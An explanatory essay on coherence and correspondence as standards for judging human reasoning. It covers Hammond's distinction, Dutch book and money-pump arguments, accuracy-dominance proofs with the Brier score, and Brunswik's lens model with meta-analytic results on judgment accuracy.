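# Coherence and correspondence as standards of good reasoning

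## The two standards and where the distinction comes from

Coherence and correspondence are two standards for assessing how well people reason. A person's judgments are coherent when they agree with one another as logic, probability theory or the axioms of rational choice require. They correspond to the world when they are accurate or when the actions that follow from them turn out well. The American psychologist Kenneth Hammond brought the terms into the study of judgment in the 1980s and 1990s. Psychologists and philosophers have since argued about which standard matters more and whether meeting one helps a person meet the other.

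Suppose Anna and Ben each guess how long a car journey with two legs will take. Anna expects 20 minutes to the motorway, 60 minutes on it, and 90 minutes in total, which is incoherent because the two legs add up to 80. Ben expects 10 minutes, 30 minutes, and 40 in total, which is coherent. The journey takes 88 minutes, so Anna's total is wrong by two minutes and Ben's by 48. Anyone could have found Anna's incoherence by arithmetic before the journey began, but they would have had to time the journey to learn that her total was nearly right.

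*How Bad Is Incoherence?*, by Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, gives an example with far more at stake. Someone who thinks it 99% probable that HIV does not cause AIDS, and 1% probable that it does, has fully coherent beliefs that are badly wrong. The South African government under Thabo Mbeki held a similar view and failed to set up a timely programme of antiretroviral treatment, and an estimated 330,000 people died as a result. Someone who gives 99.9% to the claim that HIV causes AIDS and 1% to the claim that it doesn't has incoherent beliefs, because the probabilities sum to 100.9%, but a government that acted on them would have provided the drugs.

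The comparison shows that coherence is not enough for accuracy, and that some incoherent beliefs are much better than some coherent ones. It gives no reason to think the incoherence itself helped. If the second person cut her 1% to 0.1%, she would become both coherent and slightly more accurate.

### How to test for each

Most tests of coherence for beliefs come from the rules of probability. If P(A) is the probability that a person gives to A, the axioms require that no probability be less than 0, that a certainty have probability 1, and that P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) when A and B cannot both happen. The last requirement is called additivity, and two other useful rules follow from it.

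- **Complement.** A and not-A exclude each other, and one of them must hold, so P(not-A) = 1 − P(A). The pair 99.9% and 1% breaks this rule.
- **Conjunction.** A happens either with B or without it, so P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not-B). The last term cannot be negative, and therefore P(A and B) can never exceed P(A). Someone who gives rain tomorrow a 30% chance and rain with thunder a 40% chance has committed what psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

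Bayes' rule connects a belief held before seeing evidence with the belief held after it: P(A|B) = P(A) × P(B|A) / P(B), where P(A|B) means the probability of A given B. If 1% of people have a disease, and a test comes out positive for 90% of the sick and 9% of the healthy, then the probability that someone who tests positive is sick is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0891), or about 9%. Many people first guess a far higher number because they give too little weight to the base rate of 1%.

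Preferences have coherence tests too. The best known is transitivity, which requires a person who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. A diner who prefers soup to salad, salad to pie, and pie to soup violates transitivity, and no ranking of the three dishes matches her preferences.

Accuracy needs outcomes. The usual measure for yes-or-no events is the Brier score, the average squared gap between what a person said and what happened:

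Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability stated in forecast i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. In the HIV case, the coherent denier's two probabilities have an average score of 0.98, close to the worst possible score of 1, while the incoherent pair has an average score of about 0.00005.

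Calibration is a narrower form of accuracy. A forecaster is calibrated if the events she gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability she uses. Calibration alone doesn't make her forecasts very informative. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. A rival who says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest can be just as well calibrated and have a better score of 0.09, because she has some idea which days will be wet.

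### Hammond's two camps

Hammond (1917–2015) taught at the University of Colorado for almost forty years. He had been a student of Egon Brunswik, who worked on perception and wanted to know how organisms use partly reliable cues to infer things they can't observe directly. Brunswik depicted this problem in a "lens model". According to Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, Hammond kept Brunswik's ideas alive in psychology almost single-handedly and extended them from perception to judgment.

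An early version of the distinction appears in Hammond (1986), *A Theoretically Based Review of Theory and Research in Judgment and Decision*. Hammond objected that other psychologists judged intuition against an analytical model, such as the probability calculus, but never judged analysis against a model of successful intuition. He argued that researchers who accept the "coherence theory of truth" dismiss intuition because it departs from their model, even though intuition is meant only to get the right answer. He wanted the two compared on equal terms and cited a study of his own that did this. Experienced highway engineers judged the safety of roads, and their intuitive and half-intuitive judgments were often more accurate than their analytical ones. Dhami and Mumpower report that the study used 21 engineers and 40 highways, and took the right answers from seven years of accident rates.

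That 1986 text mixes two contrasts, one between standards and one between ways of thinking. Hammond tied analysis to coherence and intuition to correspondence, but analysis can also produce accurate judgments, and intuition can also detect incoherence. For example, an engineer can use calculations to make an accurate forecast, and a listener can sense at once that a witness has contradicted himself. *Introduction to the special issue* (Dunwoody, 2009) presents the papers in a journal issue on Hammond's distinction, including one in which Kathleen Mosier made this point about pilots.

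In his later books (1996 and 2007), Hammond used the two standards to classify research in the field. He put the heuristics-and-biases programme of Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman under coherence. Its researchers typically give people a problem that a standard statistical model can solve, compare their answers with the model's, and draw conclusions about whether the thinking behind them was rational. Hammond noted that such a study can be done even where no test of accuracy exists, "in principle or fact". Under correspondence he put Brunswik's followers, who compare people's judgments with what turned out to be true and seldom ask whether the reasoning behind a judgment was rational.

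Hammond then claimed that psychologists who test for coherence tend to find people incompetent and irrational, while those who test for accuracy tend to find them well adapted. According to Dunwoody, Hammond thought that conclusions about human competence vary with the kind of criterion used, and that the field would stay in disarray until its members acknowledged this.

This description of the literature seems broadly right, though the sorting is rough. Heuristics-and-biases researchers have also studied calibration, a test of accuracy, and Brunswikians have also measured how consistently a judge applies her own policy. It's less clear that the choice of standard explains why the two camps reached different verdicts, because they also gave people different tasks, and a change of task can reverse a verdict even when the standard stays the same. Arkes and colleagues give an example. Jean Piaget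 and Bärbel Inhelder found that most children from the age of eight reason in line with class inclusion, the logical rule behind the conjunction test. Tversky and Kahneman, using problems they had selected, found that most people break it. Both pairs of researchers were testing coherence with the same rule. Hammond knew that tasks mattered, and remarked in 1986 that the best clue to what a study would discover about people's reasoning was the name of the researcher. Separating the effect of the standard from the effect of the task would require applying both standards to the same people doing the same task.

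### The theories of truth

Hammond took the terms "coherence" and "correspondence" from philosophy, where they name rival theories of truth. Dawson and Gregory (2009), in *Correspondence and coherence in science*, trace the correspondence theory back to Plato and Aristotle. On this view, a statement is true if it reflects how things are. They trace the coherence theory to Immanuel Kant and his follower Jakob Fries, who argued that people can't step outside their own minds to compare a representation with its object. On that view, people can only check a statement against a consistent body of other statements.

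Dunwoody treats the psychological standards as descendants of these theories, offering different answers to the question of how we know that a judgment is true. This works well for correspondence but much less well for coherence. A philosopher who holds the coherence theory thinks that belonging to the right sort of consistent system makes a belief true. A psychologist who finds that someone's probabilities sum to 100% doesn't conclude that they are true, because the person has only passed a minimum test and may still be as wrong as the HIV denier. The philosophical theories also compete, since each claims to be the correct account of truth, whereas a psychologist can apply both standards to the same judgment and report two results.

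Accounts of coherence also differ on what a judgment has to cohere *with*. Dunwoody proposes splitting coherence into an intrapersonal kind, agreement among one person's own beliefs, and an interpersonal kind, agreement with norms that other people accept, such as Bayes' rule. The distinction affects how we interpret the experiments. In the medical test problem above, a participant who answers 90% instead of 9% contradicts her own beliefs if she accepts the base rate and both error rates. But the experimenter supplied those numbers. A participant who doubts them, or interprets the question differently, has failed to match the experimenter's solution without necessarily contradicting herself. Answers to many textbook problems don't show which of these has happened.

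Ignaz Semmelweis's work in the 1840s is a clear case of the interpersonal kind. He found that 9.9% of mothers died each year on the Vienna maternity ward that trained medical students, who came there from dissecting corpses, compared with 3.3% on the ward that trained midwives. He had the staff wash their hands in chlorinated lime, and the death rate fell to just over 1%. His colleagues attacked the result, and the hospital gave up the practice after he left. Dawson and Gregory think the lack of a coherent explanation may have been an important factor, because without a theory of bacteria the finding didn't fit anything doctors believed. Semmelweis contradicted the medicine of his day without contradicting himself, and he was right that handwashing saved mothers' lives.

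Dunwoody also argues that Hammond left out the pragmatist theory of truth. Pragmatists, most notably William James, tied the truth of a belief to how useful it is to hold. Few people would now accept that as a definition of truth, since many useful beliefs are false. As a standard for judging reasoners, though, usefulness captures whether people achieve their goals, which accuracy does not.

### Too many meanings

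By 2015 the terms had become so popular that they were hard to use. In *The uses and abuses of the coherence-correspondence distinction*, Polonioli (2015) starts from Hammond's 2007 definitions, in which coherence is "the consistency of the elements of the person's judgment" and correspondence is the match between a judgment and the fact it is about. He then shows how far other authors moved from these definitions. Some redefined coherence as agreement with a formal model, and others stretched it to cover compensatoriness, the willingness to trade one attribute of an option against another, so that a low enough price can make up for poor safety. Polonioli replies, correctly, that compensatoriness has little to do with coherence. Someone who always buys the safest car, whatever it costs, may have consistent preferences.

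The meaning of "correspondence" drifted further, though some authors still use it to mean accuracy. Gerd Gigerenzer defends simple rules of thumb by how well they work in their environment. He and his colleague Peter Todd spoke of multiple correspondence criteria, and the list came to include speed, economy of information, evolutionary fitness and successful dealings with other people. Arkes and colleagues count health, wealth and a happy marriage among the measures, and admit in a footnote that neither "coherence" nor "correspondence" refers to a single thing. Hammond had seen little need to separate accuracy from fitness, because he thought natural selection rewards being right. But Polonioli cites work suggesting that some errors are useful to the creature that makes them.

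Because of this muddle, two researchers can agree that "correspondence is what counts" while one means true beliefs and the other means surviving children. They can also disagree about whether preferences have a correspondence standard, because a preference can't be accurate but can be good or bad for the person who has it. Polonioli would replace Hammond's two terms with rule-based rationality, which means following the relevant norm, and goal-based rationality, which means achieving one's goals. These terms capture a good deal of the dispute, but they make accuracy one goal among many, even though anyone can score a weather forecaster's accuracy without knowing her goals.

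A smaller fix is to keep Hammond's terms and divide correspondence in two. Coherence then means that a person's judgments or choices agree with one another. Correspondence means fit with the world, called *accuracy* for beliefs and *success* for the outcomes of action. A hiker who takes every crooked stick for a snake has poor accuracy, since nearly all her alarms are false. But she may still be highly successful if sidestepping a stick takes a second and a bite could kill her. She is also coherent if she sincerely gives each stick a 90% chance of being a snake and a 10% chance of being a stick.

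## The case for coherence: sure losses and avoidable inaccuracy

Anna's guess about her car journey was nearly right but incoherent, so anyone who thinks coherence matters has to explain what was wrong with it. Defenders of coherence usually give two answers. The older one is that an incoherent person will accept bets or trades that together lose her money whatever happens. The other is that, whatever happens, her beliefs are less accurate than they could have been.

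### The Dutch book

Suppose Clara gives rain tomorrow a 90% chance and no rain a 20% chance. If she bets as she believes, she will be willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if it rains for 90 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't for 20 cents. A bookmaker sells her both tickets for $1.10. Exactly one of them pays, so she gets $1 back and loses 10 cents whether or not it rains. The bookmaker has made a Dutch book against her, and he didn't need to know anything about the weather. If her probabilities had been 70% and 20%, he would have bought both tickets from her instead, paying 90 cents for a guaranteed $1.

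The conjunction fallacy also exposes a person to a sure loss. Suppose she puts the chance of rain at 30% and the chance of rain with thunder at 40%. She will then pay 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains with thunder, and accept 30 cents for a ticket that requires her to pay $1 if it rains. These trades leave her down 10 cents. If it rains with thunder, she collects a dollar and owes a dollar, and if it stays dry, neither ticket pays, so she loses 10 cents either way. If it rains without thunder, she owes a dollar and collects nothing, so she loses $1.10.

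The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti set out the general result, the Dutch book theorem, in 1937. It says that if a person's probabilities break the axioms, some set of bets at those probabilities guarantees a loss to one side. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, de Finetti called a person's probabilities "coherent" if nobody can exploit them in this way. In 1955, Lehman and Kemeny separately proved the converse, that if the probabilities obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those probabilities guarantees a loss. The argument needs the converse because becoming coherent would have little point if coherent people were just as easy to exploit.

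The size of the sure loss can also serve as a measure of incoherence. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes such a measure for testing language models, and it works equally well for people:

L = max over b of [min over outcomes of Σ bᵢ(oᵢ − pᵢ)], with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the person's probability for event i, oᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and bᵢ is the bookmaker's stake, which is negative when he sells her a ticket. He chooses the stakes that maximize his profit in whichever outcome is worst for him. L is 0 for a coherent person and 5 cents per dollar staked for Clara, because her bookmaker makes 10 cents on two $1 tickets.

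Clara can refuse to bet, and she may never meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit her. Whether incoherence costs people money in practice is a separate, empirical question. The philosopher Alan Hájek pointed out that she could even profit. If someone buys both tickets from her at her own prices, she takes in $1.10, pays out $1 and is certain to make 10 cents. Hájek called this a "Czech book", and it seems to cancel the argument, since incoherence now exposes her to sure gains as well as sure losses. His solution was to assume that people accept bets they consider better than fair, as well as fair ones. A coherent person who gives rain 85% and no rain 15% would then sell the same two tickets for 90 and 20 cents and make the same 10 cents, so the sure gain doesn't depend on being incoherent.

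Someone willing to accept each bet on its own may not be willing to accept them all together, either. The encyclopedia gives the example of a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He might take either of two $2 bets but not both, because if he lost both he would have to walk home.

Many philosophers therefore treat the sure loss as a symptom of Clara putting two different values on the same thing. They find this idea in Frank Ramsey's work of the 1920s. Her pair of tickets is worth exactly a dollar, since one of them must pay, but she values it at $1.10 when someone presents it as two tickets. Ramsey thought it absurd for a choice to depend on how the options were presented. This criticism applies even if Clara never places a bet.

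The argument still relies on an assumption about how beliefs turn into prices, and Brian Hedden noticed that it thereby takes for granted part of what it is meant to prove. If Clara pays 90 cents for the rain ticket, she gains 10 cents if it rains and loses 90 if it doesn't. The bet is usually called fair because weighting those results by 90% and 10% gives an expected gain of zero. But Clara gives dry weather a 20% chance, and with that number the bet has an expected loss of 9 cents. A defender could answer that the ticket itself, ignoring its price, is still worth 90 cents to her. That may be so, but then Clara's verdict on the bet depends on how she does the sum, which is Ramsey's complaint again. The argument therefore shows that something is wrong with how Clara values bets, but it takes a further assumption to put all the blame on her beliefs.

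### The money pump

Incoherent preferences can get a person into similar trouble. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* gives the example of a buyer choosing among three cars. Car A costs $19,000 and has four stars for safety, car B costs $18,600 and has two and a half, and car C costs $17,800 and has one. If two prices are less than $1,000 apart, the buyer takes the safer car. Otherwise she takes the cheaper one. She therefore prefers A to B and B to C, but she prefers C to A because it is $1,200 cheaper.

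Now suppose she has ordered A, and the dealer charges $10 to change an order. She pays to switch from A to C, then from C to B, then from B back to A. She has her original order again but $30 less, and the dealer can repeat the cycle. This is a money pump, the best-known argument for transitivity. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) credits the argument to Davidson and colleagues in 1955, but rejects both it and the Dutch book argument.

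A buyer who foresees the offers can protect herself. Suppose she knows that the dealer will make these three offers in order and stop if she refuses one. She can work out that if she holds an order for B, she will pay to switch to A. Accepting the second offer, B in place of C, would therefore leave her with A. She prefers C to A, so she refuses and keeps C, having paid $10 for a change she wanted. Philosophers have since designed more elaborate pumps to exploit people who plan ahead, and they still disagree about what these prove, including for AI systems.

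Planning ahead saves the buyer's money but doesn't remove the cycle in her preferences. If all three cars are on offer, she will prefer another car to whichever one she picks, so she can't use her preferences to decide which to buy. The same paper still argues that her rule is a better way to choose a car than always taking the cheapest automatic, even though the latter never produces a cycle.

### A guaranteed gain in accuracy

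The accuracy argument uses the Brier score and doesn't need a bookmaker or a car dealer. Here it is easier to add the squared errors than to average them. If it rains, Clara's penalty is (1 − 0.9)² + (0 − 0.2)² = 0.05. If it stays dry, her penalty is (0 − 0.9)² + (1 − 0.2)² = 1.45. If she had said 85% and 15%, her penalty would have been slightly lower either way.

| Chance of rain, chance of no rain | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry |
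|---|---|---|
| 90%, 20% (Clara) | 0.05 | 1.45 |
| 85%, 15% | 0.045 | 1.445 |
| 10%, 90% | 1.62 | 0.02 |

De Finetti worked on this kind of argument in a 1974 book, using squared errors, and the philosopher James M. Joyce turned it into a defence of coherence in 1998. Joyce held that accuracy is what makes a degree of belief good as a belief, so a person with needlessly inaccurate beliefs has gone wrong whether or not she ever bets. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved a very general version. They showed that for every incoherent forecast about a finite list of events, some coherent forecast has a lower penalty in every possible outcome. They also showed that if a forecast is coherent, no other forecast does at least as well in every outcome.

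Geometry shows why this is true for Clara. Each forecast is a point on a graph, with the chance of rain on the horizontal axis and the chance of no rain on the vertical axis. Rain is the point (1, 0) and dry weather is (0, 1). The coherent forecasts are the points on the straight line between these two, where the probabilities add to 1. A forecast's penalty is its squared distance from the outcome that occurs.

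Clara's forecast, (0.9, 0.2), is off the line, and the nearest point on the line is (0.85, 0.15). The path between them meets the line at a right angle, so Pythagoras' theorem applies for either outcome:

(Clara to outcome)² = (Clara to nearest coherent point)² + (nearest coherent point to outcome)²

Moving to the line improves her score by the first term on the right, which is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005. With more events, the line becomes a solid with flat faces whose corners are the possible outcomes. The angle may then be wider than a right angle, in which case her score improves even more. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, state that for other scores too, fixing incoherence improves the score in every outcome by at least the suitably measured distance to the nearest coherent forecast.

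The scoring rule must be "proper", meaning that a forecaster expects her best score from saying what she believes. Predd and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks an event is 60% likely. Under the squared rule, she expects a penalty of 0.24 if she says 60% and 0.2425 if she says 65%, so she has no reason to exaggerate. If the rule used the plain error instead of its square, saying 65% would lower her expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47. Predd and colleagues also assumed that a tiny change in a forecast changes its score only slightly. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, proved that a weaker condition is enough.

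This seems to me a better argument than the Dutch book, at least for beliefs, because it appeals to accuracy, which supporters of correspondence already want. Clara could have improved her accuracy with a little arithmetic before she knew anything about the weather.

However, the theorem guarantees only that some coherent forecast beats Clara's whether or not it rains. Very few coherent forecasts do. They must put the chance of rain between about 84.2% and 85.1%, and the chance of no rain at the remainder. Her neighbour Dan's forecast of 10% for rain and 90% for no rain is coherent, but if it rains, his penalty is 1.62 and hers is 0.05. The theorem therefore doesn't rank different people, and it gives no reason to trust a coherent stranger over an incoherent one. Whether coherent people tend to be more accurate is an empirical question.

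The guaranteed improvement may not be the sensible one, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes an example from Easwaran and Fitelson. Someone knows that a trick coin has a 70% chance of landing heads. She correctly gives heads 70%, but gives tails 60%. The coherent forecasts that beat hers in both outcomes all put heads between about 53% and 57%, which contradicts what she knows about the coin. Her evidence supports keeping heads at 70% and lowering tails to 30%. This correction isn't guaranteed to help, because if the coin lands tails, its penalty is 0.98, compared with 0.65 for her original forecast. But given the coin's actual chances, its expected penalty is 0.42, compared with 0.51 for her original forecast and 0.465 for the nearest coherent one.

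The argument also assumes that a forecast doesn't affect what happens. The encyclopedia discusses a mind reader who makes a claim true if a person gives it a probability of exactly 80% and its negation 10%, and who otherwise arranges for her to be wrong. She will be more accurate if she stays incoherent. Real forecasts can also influence events, as when a prediction that a bank will fail starts a run on it, but incoherence rarely improves accuracy so clearly in such cases.

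### Getting closer to coherence

Nobody is coherent about everything. To be coherent, a person with opinions about hundreds of possible election results and economic figures would have to check how they all bear on one another. Some versions of the axioms also require certainty in every mathematical truth. Someone who was 95% sure of Fermat's Last Theorem before anyone had proved it was incoherent by that standard, though reasonable. The case for coherence would matter little in practice if only perfect coherence had any value.

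De Bona and Staffel (2017) showed in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* that some ways of becoming less incoherent always make a person more accurate. One is to move straight towards the nearest coherent forecast. If Clara goes halfway, to 87.5% and 17.5%, her penalty falls from 0.05 to 0.04625 if it rains and from 1.45 to 1.44625 if it stays dry. That is three quarters of the improvement she would get by going all the way. The bookmaker's sure profit on the two tickets halves, from 10 cents to 5.

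Julia Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) draws on both benefits. According to Konek's summary in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Staffel argues that an incoherent person can always adjust her probabilities in a way that makes them more accurate and reduces her exposure to Dutch books. Konek thinks the argument needs a small change.

The direction of the adjustment matters. Suppose Clara leaves the chance of no rain at 20% and cuts the chance of rain to 82%. Her probabilities now sum to 102% instead of 110%, so she is much less incoherent. But if it rains, her penalty rises from 0.05 to about 0.072. She may have good evidence for the change, but becoming less incoherent doesn't guarantee a smaller penalty.

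Learning also poses a problem for *approximate coherentism*, the view that people who can't be fully coherent should at least be roughly so. *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021) objects that an incoherent person who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule can become more or less incoherent, depending on the data she sees. Two people could start with the same beliefs and update them by the same rule, and one would end up more coherent by luck. It would be odd to call her more rational. This is a good objection to grading people by their incoherence, but it doesn't affect the guaranteed gain from a well-chosen correction.

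### Does coherence matter in itself?

The philosopher Niko Kolodny argued in papers of 2005 and 2007 that people should respond to their reasons, which for beliefs means their evidence, and that they have no further duty to make their beliefs coherent. In an example from Daoust, Sam has decisive evidence that Megan is guilty. If he refuses to believe that she is guilty, he fails to respond to his evidence. If he believes that she is guilty and also believes that she is innocent, he still fails to respond to his evidence, and his beliefs contradict each other.

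Kolodny would say that the clash adds nothing to the case against Sam. No evidence could support both beliefs, so at least one of them was already a mistake. The evidence is against Megan's innocence, so Sam should stop believing she is innocent, and the clash will disappear when he does. Telling him to make his beliefs agree wouldn't help him much, since he could do that by giving up the true belief. It is also unclear why he should think about coherence at all when he is trying to work out whether Megan did it.

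Alex Worsnip replied in his book *Fitting Things Together* (2021) that the requirement to be coherent doesn't reduce to the requirement to respond well to evidence, and he argued that the two can conflict. Suppose a detective's evidence points to a particular thief, and she then gets good but misleading evidence that she has misread the case. Her total evidence may support both the belief that this person is the thief and the belief that her evidence doesn't support that conclusion. Holding both beliefs would respond to her evidence but be incoherent. For Worsnip, attitudes are incoherent when people who hold them, and see clearly that they do, are disposed to give up at least one. He thinks incoherence gives a person reason to rule out the combination when she deliberates, but doesn't determine which attitude she should drop.

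Kolodny's view is attractive for beliefs, and the trick coin supports it, because the forecaster learns what to fix from the evidence about the coin. But she can discover by arithmetic alone that something needs fixing, so checking for coherence is useful even if she has no separate reason to be coherent. Preferences are harder for his view to explain. The diner whose preferences among soup, salad and pie run in a circle needn't have misjudged any of the dishes. Each preference would be fine by itself, and the only problem is how they combine.

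Even those who think coherence matters in itself may want more than the axioms require. Risberg and Fogal (2025), in *Coherence and Incoherence*, point out that a random collection of unrelated attitudes contains no conflict but isn't coherent in any positive sense, because the attitudes don't support one another.

Tversky and Kahneman, whose experiments made incoherence famous, wrote in *Science* in 1974 that "internal consistency is not enough" for a person's probabilities to be rational. Their example was a gambler who thinks tails becomes more likely after a run of heads. His probabilities for the possible sequences of tosses can obey every axiom, so no bookmaker can make a Dutch book against him. But if he also believes that the tosses are independent, his probabilities conflict with that belief. They wanted a person's probabilities to fit everything else the person believes, including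 what they know about the subject, and warned that no simple formal procedure could test for this.

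## The lens model: how correspondence is measured

A pathologist looks at a slide of tissue from a patient with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, and estimates how severe the illness is. She can't observe how long the patient will live, but she can observe features of the tissue that are imperfect guides to survival. In Brunswik's lens model, the number of months the patient survives is the *true value*, the features of the tissue are the *cues*, and the pathologist's estimate is the *judgment*. Each cue has a validity, which is how strongly it correlates with survival among patients, and a weight, which is how much the pathologist relies on it. Brunswik drew the true value on the left, the judgment on the right and the cues in a column between them. Lines spread out from the true value to the cues and come together at the judgment, like light passing through a lens.

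To measure how well she judges, a researcher needs her estimates for many patients and each patient's actual survival. Her *achievement* is the correlation between the two. It is 1 if her estimates rise in a straight line with survival, and 0 if they have no linear relation to it.

In the 1970s, Hillel Einhorn ran such a study with three pathologists, 193 slides and nine cues. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) reports the pathologists' achievement as −0.001, so their judgments did not predict survival. That number alone doesn't show whether the slides contained little information about survival, the pathologists relied on the wrong features, or they judged similar slides differently.

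### The lens model equation

In 1964, Hursch, Hammond and Hursch published a way to separate these causes, and Tucker soon put it into the form that researchers use today. A researcher first finds the weighted sum of the cues that best predicts survival. She then finds the weighted sum that best reproduces the pathologist's judgments. Both steps are ordinary linear regressions, and their results go into one equation:

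Achievement = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

- Rₑ is the *predictability* of the task, the correlation between the true values and the weighted sum that best predicts them. It is low if the cues contain little usable information.
- Rₛ is the judge's *consistency*, the correlation between her judgments and the weighted sum that best reproduces them.
- G is her *knowledge*, the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is 1 if she weights the cues in the same proportions as the best formula does.
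- C is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained. It is above 0 if she notices something real that the formula omits, such as a feature nobody listed or a pair of features that matter only in combination.

The equation follows from how regression works. Regression splits both survival and judgment into a part that a weighted sum of the cues predicts and a remainder. If both are rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1, the predicted parts have standard deviations of Rₑ and Rₛ, and the remainders have standard deviations of √(1 − Rₑ²) and √(1 − Rₛ²). Regression leaves remainders that don't correlate with any cue, so neither remainder can correlate with the predicted part of the other quantity. Survival and judgment can therefore correlate only through their predicted parts, whose correlation is G, or through their remainders, whose correlation is C.

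Suppose a pathologist has Rₑ = 0.8, Rₛ = 0.7, G = 0.9 and C = 0. Her achievement is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. If she applied the same weights with perfect consistency, it would rise to 0.72. Perfect consistency would add much less if her weights were badly wrong. With G = 0.2, it would raise her achievement only from about 0.11 to 0.16.

Predictability (Rₑ) matters when comparing judges who do different work. A pathologist with an achievement of 0.5 has done as well as any weighted sum of the cues could if Rₑ is 0.5, but has failed to use much of the information in the cues if Rₑ is 1.

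Consistency and coherence both concern how a person's judgments fit together, but a judge can have either without the other. Suppose a pathologist sees the same slide on Monday and on Friday, and both times gives the patient a 50% chance of living at least one year and a 60% chance of living at least two. She is consistent but incoherent, because anyone who lives two years has also lived one. A colleague might give the patient a 60% chance of living at least two years on Monday and 30% on Friday, even though his probabilities obey every axiom on each day. His inconsistency would lower Rₛ, but her incoherence would not.

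Rₛ can also be low for a perfectly consistent judge, because a regression won't reproduce her judgments exactly if she follows a fixed rule that isn't a weighted sum or uses a cue the researcher left out. Showing people the same cases twice tests consistency more directly. Kaufmann and colleagues cite an average correlation of 0.78 between professionals' first and second judgments, and 0.73 in medicine, so much of the inconsistency is real.

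### How accurate people are

Karelaia and Hogarth's working paper *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007) combines five decades of lens model studies. It covers 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgments from 78 papers, with an average achievement of 0.55. The published version (2008) covers 249 tasks from 86 papers and also describes achievement as fairly high on average.

Kaufmann and colleagues combined 31 studies with 49 tasks and found a lower average of 0.39. They estimated that the average would have been 0.45 if the studies had measured judgments and true values without error.

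| Average | Karelaia and Hogarth, working paper | Kaufmann and colleagues, uncorrected | Kaufmann and colleagues, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Knowledge (G) | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Consistency (Rₛ) | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Predictability (Rₑ) | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

In the working paper, C averaged only 0.05. Kaufmann and colleagues left it out because earlier work had found it to be small.

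Much of the gap between 0.55 and 0.39 probably comes from the choice of studies. Kaufmann and colleagues excluded studies in which people got feedback or could learn during the task, because they thought people seldom get such help in daily life. Karelaia and Hogarth included these studies, which supplied 186 of their 259 tasks. Average achievement was 0.60 on the learning tasks and 0.44 on the others.

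The corrected figure of 0.45 is harder to interpret. If a professional judges the same case differently on different occasions, part of the correction treats the inconsistency as measurement error and removes its estimated effect. But her patients have to rely on the judgment she actually makes, so 0.39 is a better guide to how accurate people are in practice.

These averages give only moderate support to Hammond's claim that people tend to look well adapted when researchers test their accuracy. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, about 30% for 0.55 and 15% for 0.39. Achievement also varied greatly between tasks. In the studies that Kaufmann and colleagues collected, four weather forecasters had an achievement of 0.96 for the next day's maximum temperature, while prison staff predicting which new inmates would be violent scored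 −0.01. Average achievement was 0.50 in business and 0.22 in psychology.

People don't seem to think worse when a task is less predictable. Across the tasks Karelaia and Hogarth analyzed, predictability was almost uncorrelated with knowledge (−0.01) and consistency (0.08). Low achievement on an unpredictable task may therefore reflect the limits of the cues more than any fault in the judge.

People also get better with practice. In the learning tasks for which Karelaia and Hogarth had before-and-after figures, achievement rose by 0.18 on average. Information about how the cues relate to the true value helped people use the cues better, but there was no evidence that telling people only the outcome of each case did. Experience alone may therefore not make people accurate. A single outcome is a poor guide to which weights to change, because a patient may die early for reasons that no slide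 could have shown.

The evidence on experts is weak. Kaufmann and colleagues found an average achievement of 0.37 for experts and 0.40 for students, but these groups mostly did different tasks. Only the weather forecasting study compared them directly, and it had just two experts and two students.

### Why a model of the judge can beat the judge

The weighted sum that best reproduces a pathologist's judgments is a linear model of her judgment. A researcher can build this model without knowing how long any patient lived, and then use its output in place of the pathologist's judgments. Psychologists call this substitution *bootstrapping*, which is unrelated to the statistical method of the same name.

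The model can be more accurate than the pathologist it copies because it is more consistent. Suppose she is sometimes tired or distracted, so that she rates one slide too severe and a similar slide too mild. Over many slides these slips tend to cancel out in the regression, and the weights describe her usual policy. The model applies that policy to every slide, so Rₛ becomes 1 and its achievement is G × Rₑ. The pathologist in the earlier example had an achievement of 0.50, and her model would have 0.72.

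The model leaves out anything she knew that wasn't in its cues. If C were above 0, her achievement would be higher than 0.50, but the model's would still be 0.72. With the other numbers unchanged, C would have to exceed about 0.50 for her to beat the model. Karelaia and Hogarth's average C was 0.05 for all tasks and 0.17 for tasks with experts.

In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, the average achievement was 0.55 for judges and 0.64 for linear models of the judges. A formula fitted to the true values would have reached 0.79, the average of Rₑ, but fitting one requires a record of outcomes. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the models' accuracy from the same cases the studies had used to fit them, and they point out that a proper test needs new cases. A regression fits some of the chance patterns in its data, so it looks more accurate on those cases than it will be on new ones.

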